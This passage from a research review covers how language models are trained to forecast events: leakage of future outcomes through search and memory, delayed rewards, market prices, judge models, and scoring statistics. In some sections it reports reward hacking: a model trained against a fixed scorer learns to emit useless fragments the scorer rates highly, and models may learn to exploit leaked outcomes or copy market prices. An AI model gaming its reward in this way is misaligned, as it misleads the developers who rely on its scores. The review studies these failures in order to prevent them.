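- A blocklist stops the model from opening prediction-market sites and known copies of them.
- A date filter drops pages with later dates and deletes individual lines that contain later facts.
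- Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, reads each remaining result along with the question and decides whether to keep it.

The third layer uses a language model to handle undated pages and indirect giveaways. Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labeled examples. The four other models tested made errors, but only by removing good evidence. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) also puts a language model between the forecaster and the web.

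Filters inevitably remove useful pages too. In the transcript about a possible meeting between Trump and Iran, the filter blocked the first two pages that the trained model tried to open, one of them a Wikipedia article about the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement. The model nearly answered without any evidence that the two countries were negotiating. Its last search found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 about the talks, and it raised its estimate from 8% to 75% before settling on 20%.

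On the same question, Claude Opus 4.5 was denied access to a more relevant page, a Wikipedia article on the negotiations. The rejection message cited a date in the article, 18 June 2026, which was a week after the forecast date. The message itself leaks a little information, since it reveals that something worth recording happened that day. With enough training, a model might learn to treat such messages as evidence.

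Paleka and colleagues also object that blocking an updated article can make a question easier than it was at the time. Before the update, the article may have contained misleading evidence that would have made an honest forecaster's prediction worse.

### Checking each claim in the reasoning

None of these measures stops a model from using what it remembers. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) therefore check the model's reasoning with a system called TimeSPEC. The forecasting model first searches with a date filter and drafts a forecast. A supervising model splits the draft into single claims and looks up when each one became public. If any claim is too recent, the forecaster searches again and writes a new draft, which the supervisor also checks. A final step produces the forecast using only the question and the approved claims.

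To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim affects the prediction by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. The leaked share is

Σ |φ_i| ℓ_i / Σ |φ_i|

where φ_i is the influence of claim i and ℓ_i is 1 if the claim became public after the forecast date and 0 otherwise. If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first is too recent, the leaked share is 60%.

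Three models answered 1,942 old forecasting questions. With date-filtered search alone, the leaked share was 4.7% to 13.1%. TimeSPEC cut it to 0.8% to 1.8% and worsened the Brier score by only 0.003 to 0.015. On 827 newer questions, whose answers the models could not have memorized, the leaked share with date-filtered search alone was still 17% to 19%. Those leaks must have come from the search results.

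The cost in performance varied much more between three other tasks. Performance runs from 0 to 1, on a different scale for each task.

| Task | Leaked share, search only | Leaked share, TimeSPEC | Performance, search only | Performance, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking stocks by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 73.3% | 12.2% | 0.724 | 0.613 |
| Predicting basketball players' salaries | 61.7% | 12.8% | 0.889 | 0.695 |
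| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 32.5% | 5.9% | 0.835 | 0.818 |

No one could have ranked stocks well in December 2019 without knowing that a pandemic was coming, so much of the performance on that task came from hindsight. Removing the leaks made little difference for court rulings, which depend mostly on older law. Leaked claims still accounted for 12% of the influence on the lower stock score, so Zhang and colleagues are too generous in interpreting that score as what an honest analyst could have achieved.

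Hindsight can also affect which true claims a model picks. A model that remembers the pandemic could justify a bet on an online retailer using only facts from 2019, all of which would pass the check. TimeSPEC also takes a lot of computation, since each forecast needs several rounds of searching and checking. Zhang and colleagues used it on finished models, but a developer using it in training would have to run it on every rollout.

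### Estimating how much a leak improved a score

Researchers often look for memorized answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Models know more about the world close to their cutoff, so their scores drop on later events even without leakage.

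They also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate the two. If a model's average Brier score before its cutoff is 0.15, leakage could have improved it by anything from 0 to 0.85, and adding more questions doesn't narrow the range. An estimate needs outside information, which can come from two places:

- If the cutoff is known, the analyst can look for a sudden jump in error there. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorized outcomes stop at the cutoff.
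- If another model is known to be free of leakage on the same questions, the analyst can compare the two. Suppose the suspect model's error rises by 0.05 from the earlier period to the later one and the clean model's rises by 0.03. The estimated leakage is 0.02, and adding it to the suspect model's Brier score on the earlier questions gives a corrected score.

The comparison works only if being close to the events helps both models equally. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model, the leakage estimate for one Qwen model rose to 0.055. They found no significant leakage when they used a better-matched clean model.

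Partial leaks are surprisingly valuable. Suppose leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the actual outcome. If the honest Brier score is b, the improvement is

b × w(2 − w)

An honest forecast of 20% on the tariff question has a Brier score of 0.64. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, lowers the score to 0.16. This drop is three quarters of the improvement that would come from knowing the outcome for certain. The formula also implies that a leak earns the most extra reward in training on questions where an honest forecast would have been badly wrong.

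To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Training on a single document with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

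The jump at the artificial cutoff was 0.052, roughly twice the true average improvement of 0.024. One reason was that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no". This made its forecasts worse on questions after the cutoff and widened the gap. A jump therefore shows leakage but doesn't measure exactly how much it improved the score.

Among the real models tested, GPT-5.5 was the one clear case of leakage. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124. The comparison behind this estimate used forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made before the events, and it had only 60 questions on one side of the cutoff. A separate comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. Five other models had looked suspicious on the simple before-and-after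 check but showed no significant leakage at the dates tested. These tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1, and many of the gains from training are about that size. Correcting for leakage can also repair only a score, so a model that has already learned from leaked answers has to be trained again.

### Evidence from trained forecasters

No published study appears to have documented a forecasting model learning to search for leaked outcomes during training. The best evidence of harm is indirect. It comes from the model that got worse on questions with giveaways and the one that overfitted when it was trained on the same questions twice.

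Such learning could easily go unnoticed. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training a 120-billion-parameter model on 147 kinds of task. They checked its attempts every one to three days and made 305 fixes to the tasks during the run. Some public coding tasks leaked the answer, for instance by leaving the finished solution in the project's version history. Most forecasting studies describe much less checking of their training runs, so the lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that leaks are rare.

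### What live forecasting does not remove

If the event hasn't happened yet, no web page, memory or question wording can reveal its outcome. But some live questions are nearly settled before they officially resolve, for example when a match is under way. ForecastGym therefore stops collecting evidence when the event starts and leaves out markets priced below 10% or above 90%.

The current market price is still available in live forecasting. Tao and colleagues hide any search result that shows the price of the question's own market. Without that price, all the models they tested forecast less accurately than the market.

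Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the market price and measuring how much the model improves on it. In GRPO training, this would limit the value of copying the price. If all eight rollouts on a question repeat the price, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The model can learn from a question only when some rollouts depart from the price.

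## Waiting for the outcome, and what can stand in for it

Live forecasting prevents most leaks, but the trainer has to wait for the outcomes. If every question takes 90 days to resolve and the model must learn from one batch before it attempts the next, it can complete about four rounds a year. Turtel and colleagues gave each model 200 training steps when they compared five scoring rules, and at one step every 90 days, a single run of that length would take about 49 years.

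A trainer can avoid the pauses by asking new questions every day. After the first 90 days, outcomes arrive daily, so the trainer can update the model daily. But each update uses rollouts that the model wrote 90 days earlier, and the model has changed since. GRPO works best on text that the current model would write, and older rollouts reveal less about what the model now gets wrong. The trainer could have the current model attempt the old questions again with a saved copy of the evidence, but this would be a backtest.

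### How far ahead a backtest can look

A backtest involves no waiting, but it limits the horizon. The forecast date has to fall after the model's knowledge cutoff and the outcome has to be known already, so no horizon can exceed the time since the cutoff. Long horizons also leave few possible forecast dates. If the cutoff was twelve months ago, one-month questions can start at any time in the first eleven months, but eleven-month questions can start only in the first month. The eleven-month questions therefore all cover nearly the same period, and their outcomes depend on the same few surprises.

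Each new base model requires a new set of questions. Ye and colleagues trained a model released on 28 July 2025, using forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. If they switched to a model released in March 2026, it might have memorized the answers to any of those questions, and new questions could at first have only very short horizons.

The horizons in published training runs have been short:

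- *FutureWorld* used one day.
- The training questions of Ye and colleagues had a median horizon of 8 days.
- *Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, used horizons from days to several weeks.
- The comparison of five scoring rules used 7 to 90 days.

These studies therefore say little about whether outcome rewards improve forecasts more than three months ahead.

### Live training with a one-day wait

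*FutureWorld* trains on live questions and keeps the wait as short as possible. Its software collects upcoming events from 72 websites and uses templates to turn them into questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. A language model removes questions that are unverifiable, trivial or unsafe. The program then picks 500 of the roughly 2,000 that remain each day, with a balanced mix of topics.

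At 20:00 the model starts four attempts at each question and must search the web at least once in each attempt. The program stores the complete rollouts without a reward. At 20:30 the next evening, it looks up the outcomes with a separate routine for each website and fills in the rewards. The reward is the negative Brier score, or −1 if the rollout gave no valid probability. GRPO then updates the model from the stored rollouts.

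The researchers ran this loop for eight days with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They saved a version of each model every day, then had all the versions, including the untrained ones, answer the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from one version to the next, and the gains covered most subject areas. The trained models also did better on a separate test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no questions. In some cases they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

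So delayed rewards can train a model, at least when the delay is one day, but it is less clear what the models learned. The researchers did not block access to betting odds or prediction markets, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up other people's forecasts. Predicting tomorrow's temperature in Dallas also takes little of the reasoning that a question about next year would need.

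Even with a one-day horizon, the program found no answer at the scheduled time for an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days, and it discarded them without trying again. At 500 questions a day, that wastes about 178 questions and 713 rollouts daily. Some websites had not yet published the result, and some events may have been postponed or canceled. The researchers acknowledge the waste and leave longer delays to future work. For their separate daily test, they wait an extra day before looking up the answers.

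Discarding questions can also bias the training. If a website is quicker to report that an event happened than to confirm that it didn't, too many of the remaining questions will have yes answers.

### Why early answers mislead

This bias gets much worse at long horizons. For example, 100 events might each have a 20% chance of happening within a year, spread evenly over the year. As with the tariff question, a "no" becomes final only at the deadline.

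| Months since the forecast | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 6 | 11 | 0 | 89 |
| 9 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| 12 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

A trainer who updates the model after three months, using only the resolved questions, has five questions that all resolved yes. An honest forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 on each, and a forecast of 99% gets almost 0. The model learns that such events always happen. Questions about whether something will last have the opposite bias.

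Leaving every question out until its deadline, the remedy for the same problem in backtests, brings back the full wait.

Alternatively, the trainer can ask when the event will happen. Mantic's model already forecasts roughly this way, using weighted scenarios for the date. In a June 2026 blog post, *Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0 also recommends predicting dates, but for a different reason, because it discourages rollouts that simply answer 0% or 100%. A forecast of the date implies a probability that the event happens in the first three months, here about 5%. After three months, the trainer can score that probability on all 100 events, counting the 95 open ones as "not yet". The score is fair, but it tests only the first three months of the forecast.

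### A later forecast as the target

In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Richard Sutton proposed training a forecaster on its own later forecasts. His example is a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The usual method waits until Saturday to raise or lower Monday's forecast, depending on whether it rained. Sutton's method raises the forecast for conditions like Monday's on Tuesday, when the new forecast is made.

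The method relies on the fact that a good forecast equals the average of the forecasts that might follow it. This equality holds because forecasters who expect their probability to be higher tomorrow should raise it today.

A later forecast is also a less noisy target than the outcome. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and next week's news will move a good forecast to either 15% or 25%, with equal probability. Next week's forecast then has a variance of 0.0025, while the outcome has a variance of 0.16, which is 64 times as much.

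Sutton tested the idea on a toy problem in which a marker moves left or right at random until it reaches one end of a row. The task was to predict from the marker's position whether it would finish at the right end. When trained repeatedly on small sets of examples, methods that used later predictions had lower errors than the method that used only final outcomes.

A model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. For example, a model that forecasts 50% on every date matches its own later forecasts perfectly. Sutton's method avoids this by using the real outcome as the final target, so accurate information spreads back from the last forecast to the earlier ones. If the outcome is still years away, there is no real result yet to correct the forecasts.

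Later forecasts also have to be better than earlier ones, and a language model's may not be. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared how small DeepSeek R1 models and human forecasters changed their forecasts as news came in. Giving the models all the news so far, instead of only the latest update, did not consistently bring them closer to the humans. For the larger models, it often made the direction of their changes worse. They changed their forecasts in response to minor news even when the human forecasts stayed the same. Newer models may handle this better, but a trainer would have to check before using their later forecasts as targets.

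Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every dated forecast against the actual outcome.

### Market prices

A market price is available immediately, even for events years away. It also avoids the noise of a single yes-or-no outcome, which can give a worse forecast a higher score than a better one.

To see how much this noise matters, Levy trained a small model in three ways on arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. The model got about 75% of the problems right when trained on the true answers, and 67.5% when the reward depended only on the format of its answer. For the third way, Levy treated each problem's answer as a percentage chance and rewarded the model according to a yes or no simulated with that chance. The model got about 65% right after 512 examples, so the noisy rewards seem to have made it less accurate than rewarding format alone.

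Levy therefore trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to match the prices of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket questions. All three sizes improved to about the same level, which suggests that the short news summaries they received limited their performance. An attempt to train on real outcomes, with access to old versions of Wikipedia articles, failed because the models ended up answering 50% to every question.

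That failure is weak evidence about outcome rewards in general. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets that the outcome experiments used GRPO's division by the standard deviation and says this weakens their results.

ivy0 tried both targets and switched from prices to outcomes. Training on prices was more stable and quickly improved forecasts on heavily traded questions, but the improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of question. ivy0 suspects that the model had learned to find other people's forecasts online, which works only for popular topics. The post gives no measurements for this comparison, so it is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

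Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. Prices can be wrong because of thin trading, herding or traders' mistakes. Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance for a type of event that happens 20% of the time. A model trained on prices learns to predict 30%, however many questions it sees. Individual outcomes are noisy, but the noise averages out over many events. The average of 16 independent outcomes has a variance of 0.01, which equals the squared error of the price, so outcomes are the better target when there are more than 16 similar events.

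Prices also become less reliable when the outcome is years away. A contract that is certain to pay $1 in three years is worth about 89 cents today if money can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Unless the site pays interest, traders have little reason to push the price higher, and a model trained on these prices would learn to be underconfident.

### Other forecasters' answers

Most long-range questions have no market. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same. On questions with known answers, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded with a proper scoring rule.

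The method needs groups that cannot coordinate and do not share the same mistakes, but copies of one model share almost all of their mistakes. The eight rollouts on the tariff question ranged from 5% to 40%, with a median of 13.5%. If the reward depended on closeness to the median, the rollouts at 12% and 15% would earn the most, and the rollout at 40%, which had the best score once the deal was announced, would earn the least. Repeated training on this reward would make the rollouts more alike whether or not they became more accurate.

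Using different companies' models would help only partly, because they learn from much of the same text.

### Checking forecasts against each other

Some forecasting mistakes can be detected before the outcome is known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that assigns each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election. If the model had to trade at its own prices, somebody could sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents. The seller would collect $1.20, pay out at most $1 and keep at least 20 cents whoever won. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

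One system generates related questions and applies ten consistency checks to a model's forecasts, including whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% and whether rewording a question changes the forecast. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores later. A developer can run the checks immediately, even on questions about the distant future.

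Consistency is much less useful as the sole reward, since forecasts can be consistent and wrong. A model that answered 50% for every event and its opposite would perfectly pass the check that the two probabilities add up to 100%. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was found in models not trained to pass the checks, and it could weaken if models were rewarded for passing them. Training also made OpenForecaster much more accurate but only slightly more consistent, so a change in one can be a poor measure of the change in the other.

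The checks are more useful for finding mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of one Metaculus tournament for bots improved its forecasts by asking related questions together. For example, when asked whether the economy would shrink for the first time in the fall, it also considered summer and winter.

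### Earlier events as proxies

A proxy outcome is an earlier event that helps to predict the final one. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of predicting whether a customer will finish an e-book. Finding out can take months, but after one day a bookseller knows whether the customer has read a third of the book.

The forecast can then have two parts, one for the chance of a fast start and one for the chance of finishing after a fast or slow start. Suppose 30% of customers start fast, and that 60% of fast starters and 5% of slow starters finish. The forecast is

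0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 21.5%

The bookseller can update the 30% every day, while the other two numbers change only as customers finish or give up. If an advertisement raises the share of fast starters to 40%, the forecast rises to 27% at once. That forecast will be too high if the advertisement attracts people who start quickly but soon lose interest.

To reduce such errors, Mann and colleagues added a correction that uses everything else known about the customer and the book. On two real data sets, the corrected forecast beat both the simple two-part forecast and a forecast that ignored the proxy.

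Economists use proxies to estimate the long-term effects of policies. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early results into one prediction:

h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

where S stands for the early results, Y is the long-term outcome, and older data show how the two are related. The estimated effect of a policy is the average of h for people who received it minus the average for people who did not.

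They tested this on a job training program in California. Using only the first year and a half of employment data, they could estimate the program's average effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was 35% smaller than when they used the long-term data directly.

The estimate is right only if the policy affects the long-term outcome entirely through the early results, and if the past relationship between the two still holds. A program that pushes people into the first available job could raise early employment without helping them later. The method also needs large, stable data sets, which are rare in politics. A trainer could easily check a one-year inflation forecast against the three-month figure, but an equally good early sign of a coup is hard to find.

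### Grading the reasoning

A judge model can grade a forecast as soon as the forecaster writes it. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6 this way, without using any outcomes.

Their model works in stages. After each line of research, it writes a summary with its current probabilities, the evidence so far and what to look up next. The program then deletes the raw search results, and the model continues from the summary. The judge, GLM-5.2, grades every stage on the searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. The average grade runs from 0 to 1, but serious errors such as invented facts or leaked outcomes bring the reward down to −1.

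The researchers tested the model on live questions. These are the Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with summaries | not tested | 0.193 |
| After learning to write summaries from examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
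| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Market price | not tested | 0.134 |

PPO is a reinforcement learning method related to GRPO, but it learns to estimate the expected reward instead of using a group average. The PPO version scored best on both tests among the AI systems compared, ahead of GPT-5.5 and models with more than a trillion parameters. It also scored better than its own judge, whose score on the Polymarket questions was 0.174. However, the larger models and the judge did not have the summary tool.

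On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before the judge's grades were used. The summaries and the imitation training lowered the Brier score by 0.059, and PPO, which used the grades, lowered it by another 0.015. Chance alone could produce a shift nearly that large. If the two models' scores on a question typically differed by 0.15, chance would shift the average difference over 126 questions by about 0.013. PPO's gain on ForecastBench, 0.041, is more convincing.

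The grades did not always help. When the researchers trained the model without summaries and gave one grade to each whole attempt, PPO worsened the Polymarket score by 0.017, but GRPO improved it.

Chai and colleagues justify their approach with 150 attempts by leading models to answer 30 Polymarket questions. The models predicted the right outcome about as often when their reasoning was faulty as when no faults were detected. The researchers conclude that outcomes cannot reveal bad reasoning. But the faults they looked for may hardly affect accuracy, in which case rewarding models for avoiding them would be of little use. Thirty questions are too few to decide between these explanations. The researchers also did not train the same model on outcomes, so the study cannot show which reward works better.

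### A judge that outcomes keep correcting

A model trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) proposes using the judge for immediate rewards and correcting it whenever real outcomes arrive.

They tested this on programming, where running the code gives the true result. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps using GRPO. A simple scoring program estimated how good each piece of code was from its surface features. In one run, the scorer never changed. In another, the researchers ran the code from 10% of the rollouts and refitted the scorer on the results every 25 steps. A third run used the same schedule but took its corrections from a language model's opinion. These were the results at the end of training:

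| Source of the reward | Average reward | True result from running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Scorer corrected by a language model | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Scorer corrected by real results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running all the code | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the fixed scorer, the true result rose to 0.617 and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens that the scorer rated highly. Correcting the scorer with real results preserved most of the performance with about a tenth of the testing. Each condition was run only once.

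Forecasting would be harder because the corrections would come late. In this experiment, the code ran immediately, so each correction covered what the model had just learned to exploit. If outcomes took 90 days and the training run took a week, the run would end before the first correction arrived, so the scorer would in effect be the fixed one.

A trainer could slow down whenever the scorer became unreliable, but would need a way to detect this. Reddy and Karmakar proposed measuring how far the scorer's estimates were from the latest real results. In the test, this measure had almost no relationship with how much the model was exploiting the scorer (the rank correlation was 0.06, and they had set 0.5 as the minimum for success).

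How a judge's errors are corrected also matters. In a separate test with language models as judges, showing a judge a list of its past errors made its later scores worse. Training a small model to correct the judge's scores reduced the errors by 59%.

### Simulated worlds

A simulation can produce distant outcomes in a short time. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source empire-building strategy game. Computer players start a game, then the program pauses it and writes a report on the state of the world. A model answers questions about the future, and the program resumes the game to find the answers. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives the example of asking whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60.

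The benchmark is a test, but a trainer could also use its games for rewards. Newly generated games would provide a nearly unlimited supply of questions whose outcomes no model could have memorized. The games also contain wars and conquests that suddenly end a trend, so they can show whether a model is too confident that the trend will continue. But a model might learn how Freeciv works and little about real governments, so any gain would have to be confirmed on real events.

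### What is known about forecasts over years

Few of the long-range forecasts people have made can be scored. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Most were too vague to check or gave no probabilities. Many others had no simple baseline to show whether the questions had been difficult. He concluded that past studies provide little evidence about how accurate careful long-range forecasts can be.

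*Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) reports the best-known result, which is that the accuracy of experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

A later study found some skill at much longer horizons. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders lie. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not border changes. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage. The study deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, so it probably overstates how accurate long-range forecasting is in general.

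This uncertainty would make training difficult even if the outcomes were available. A model that answers ten-year questions with base rates may have failed to learn, or base rates may be the best possible forecasts. Without a record of better forecasts on the same questions, a trainer can't tell which.

### Training on old text to lengthen backtests

A model trained only on text from before 1914 could forecast events 25 years ahead, and the trainer could look up the answers today. The *History LLMs* project at the University of Zurich (2025) trained models of this kind, with 4 billion parameters, on text that ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a series with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. Both groups made their models for research in history, social science or finance, not to train forecasters.

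The main problem is the small amount of old text. The Zurich models were pretrained on 80 billion tokens, while the Qwen3 models used in several forecasting studies were pretrained on about 36 trillion, or about 450 times as many. A model pretrained on so little text may be too weak to do the reasoning that later training is meant to reinforce. Dating errors are another risk, since a copy of a book from 1900 can include a preface from 1950.

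Questions with long horizons also provide fewer independent lessons than their number suggests. A trainer could write thousands of questions set in 1913 about Europe in 1920, but the First World War would affect most of the answers, so the model would mostly be learning from one event. What it learned about the politics of empires might also not apply to the present.

Lee and colleagues suggest training modern models on past events that they remember poorly. This would extend backtests to before the knowledge cutoff, but the trainer would have to prove that the model had forgotten each outcome. As with other partial leaks, even a vague memory would greatly raise the reward. The events that models remember worst also tend to be obscure, which makes their outcomes the hardest for a resolver to verify.

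## How little one outcome teaches

An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. In those cases, a forecaster who honestly answered 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who answered 50% without reading anything. If two rollouts on such a question end in answers of 80% and 50%, training therefore favors the worse one a fifth of the time. Trainers rely on a large number of questions to average out these errors, and they often need more questions than they have.

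Sport shows how misleading one result can be. A 2025 research note from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reports simulations of games between evenly matched teams. In about half of the games, the losing team had at some point been at least a 2:1 favorite, meaning it had at least a two-thirds chance of winning. Even perfect forecasts would produce this pattern. A team that starts with a 50% chance wins half its games, and if its chance moves in small steps, it passes through two thirds on the way to every win. Because teams at two thirds win two thirds of the time, the team must reach that level in three quarters of its games. It loses a third of those, which is a quarter of all games. The same is true of its opponent, so in half of all games the loser was once a 2:1 favorite.

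### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose that every event in a set has a true chance of 60%. One forecaster always says 60% and another always says 50%. When an event happens, the honest forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.09 (0.16 against 0.25). When it doesn't, the score is worse by 0.11 (0.36 against 0.25). The average lead is

0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01

On a single question, the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.098, ten times its average. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is 0.098 / √n, so the expected lead reaches two standard errors at 384 questions. Even then, the measured lead will fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about 750 questions.

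For a true chance q and a rival whose forecast is off by d, the number of questions at which the expected lead equals two standard errors is

16 q(1 − q) / d²

The table applies this to events with a 60% chance.

| Rival's forecast | Average lead of the honest forecaster | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 96 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 55% | 0.0025 | 1,536 |
| 58% | 0.0004 | 9,600 |

Detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions. Outcomes can therefore expose a large error quickly, but detecting an error of a few percentage points takes thousands of questions.

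Some published comparisons use far fewer questions than this. Afifi and colleagues report that their model led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.002 on 265 questions. If two models' scores on a question typically differ by 0.1, establishing a lead that small would take about 10,000 questions. They also report a lead of 0.007 on 104 questions with market prices between 30% and 70%, and argue that training helps most on such questions. But the standard error there is about 0.01, so this lead could also be luck. On the same 104 questions, their model led two Gemini models by 0.042 and 0.045, which is harder to attribute to chance.

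Luck also affects what a model learns. In Levy's arithmetic experiment, where simulated coin flips replaced the true answers, two runs differed only in the flips. One ended closer to the model trained on true answers, and the other closer to the model rewarded only for the format of its answers.

Taking more rollouts per question doesn't reduce this noise, because they all share one outcome. It can also reward extreme forecasts. ivy0's post on forecasting, also published as *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, points out that a very large group will always contain one rollout that says 0% and one that says 100%, and one of those two gets the best score whatever happens. An honest 60% has a better average score than either, but it never gets the best score on any single question. The post reports that this is a big problem for small models and less of one for large models, whose rollouts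 are mostly reasonable.

### Rare events

If an event has a 1% chance each time, the probability that it never happens in n independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 299 trials. A tester who sees no events therefore needs about 300 questions to reject a 1% chance at the usual 5% level, and about 3,000 to reject a 0.1% chance. Afifi and colleagues trained on only 2,113 questions. That would be too few to reject a 0.1% chance even if every question concerned such an event, and they excluded questions with a market price below 10%.

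The Brier score also gives a model little incentive to get small probabilities right. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.009², or about 0.00008, to the expected penalty. Forecasting 90% when the true probability is 70% adds 0.04, about 500 times as much. But for an insurer, the first error could be worse, because it would make the fair price of a policy look ten times too high.

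The log score narrows the gap:

| Error | Average cost, Brier score | Average cost, log score |
|---|---|---|
| Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.007 |
| Saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| Saying 90% when the truth is 70% | 0.04 | 0.154 |

Under the log score, the penalty for the error about the 70% event is only 23 times the penalty for overstating the rare one. The log score's penalty for understating a danger is also twice its penalty for overstating it by the same factor, while the Brier score penalizes the two equally.

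But a different scoring formula can't supply evidence that the outcomes don't contain. If one forecaster always says 0.1% and another always says 1%, the first leads by 2.7 points in total log score after 300 questions without an event. A single event would cut that lead by 2.3 points. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether the sample happens to include an event. In training, the model would get hundreds of tiny updates towards lower forecasts and then, perhaps, one very large update towards higher ones. Clipping probabilities at 0.1%, as Turtel and colleagues did, limits the size of the large update.

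Mixing rare events with even-odds questions hides skill at forecasting the rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that have a 50% base rate and 50 that have a 5% base rate, graded by Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rates averages 0.149. A second predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the rest, and averages 0.125. A third has no special insight into rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions, and averages about 0.10. A trainer who picks the model with the best average would choose the third forecaster over the one that predicts rare events perfectly.

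The third forecaster and the one who foresees every rare event almost tie on the log score. If the third forecaster gets to 0.15 by giving well-calibrated forecasts of about 82% and 18%, its average log score is −0.338, compared with −0.347 for the other. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the log score and calibration alongside the Brier score. A trainer who mainly cares about rare events would do even better to score them separately.

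### Questions that share a cause

All these calculations assume independent questions, but one election can settle hundreds of questions about taxes, appointments and student loans. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the effect with a toy example. Somebody secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, every later flip has a one-third chance. A forecaster who can't see the hidden coin should say 50% for each flip.

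When every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, the standard formula for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

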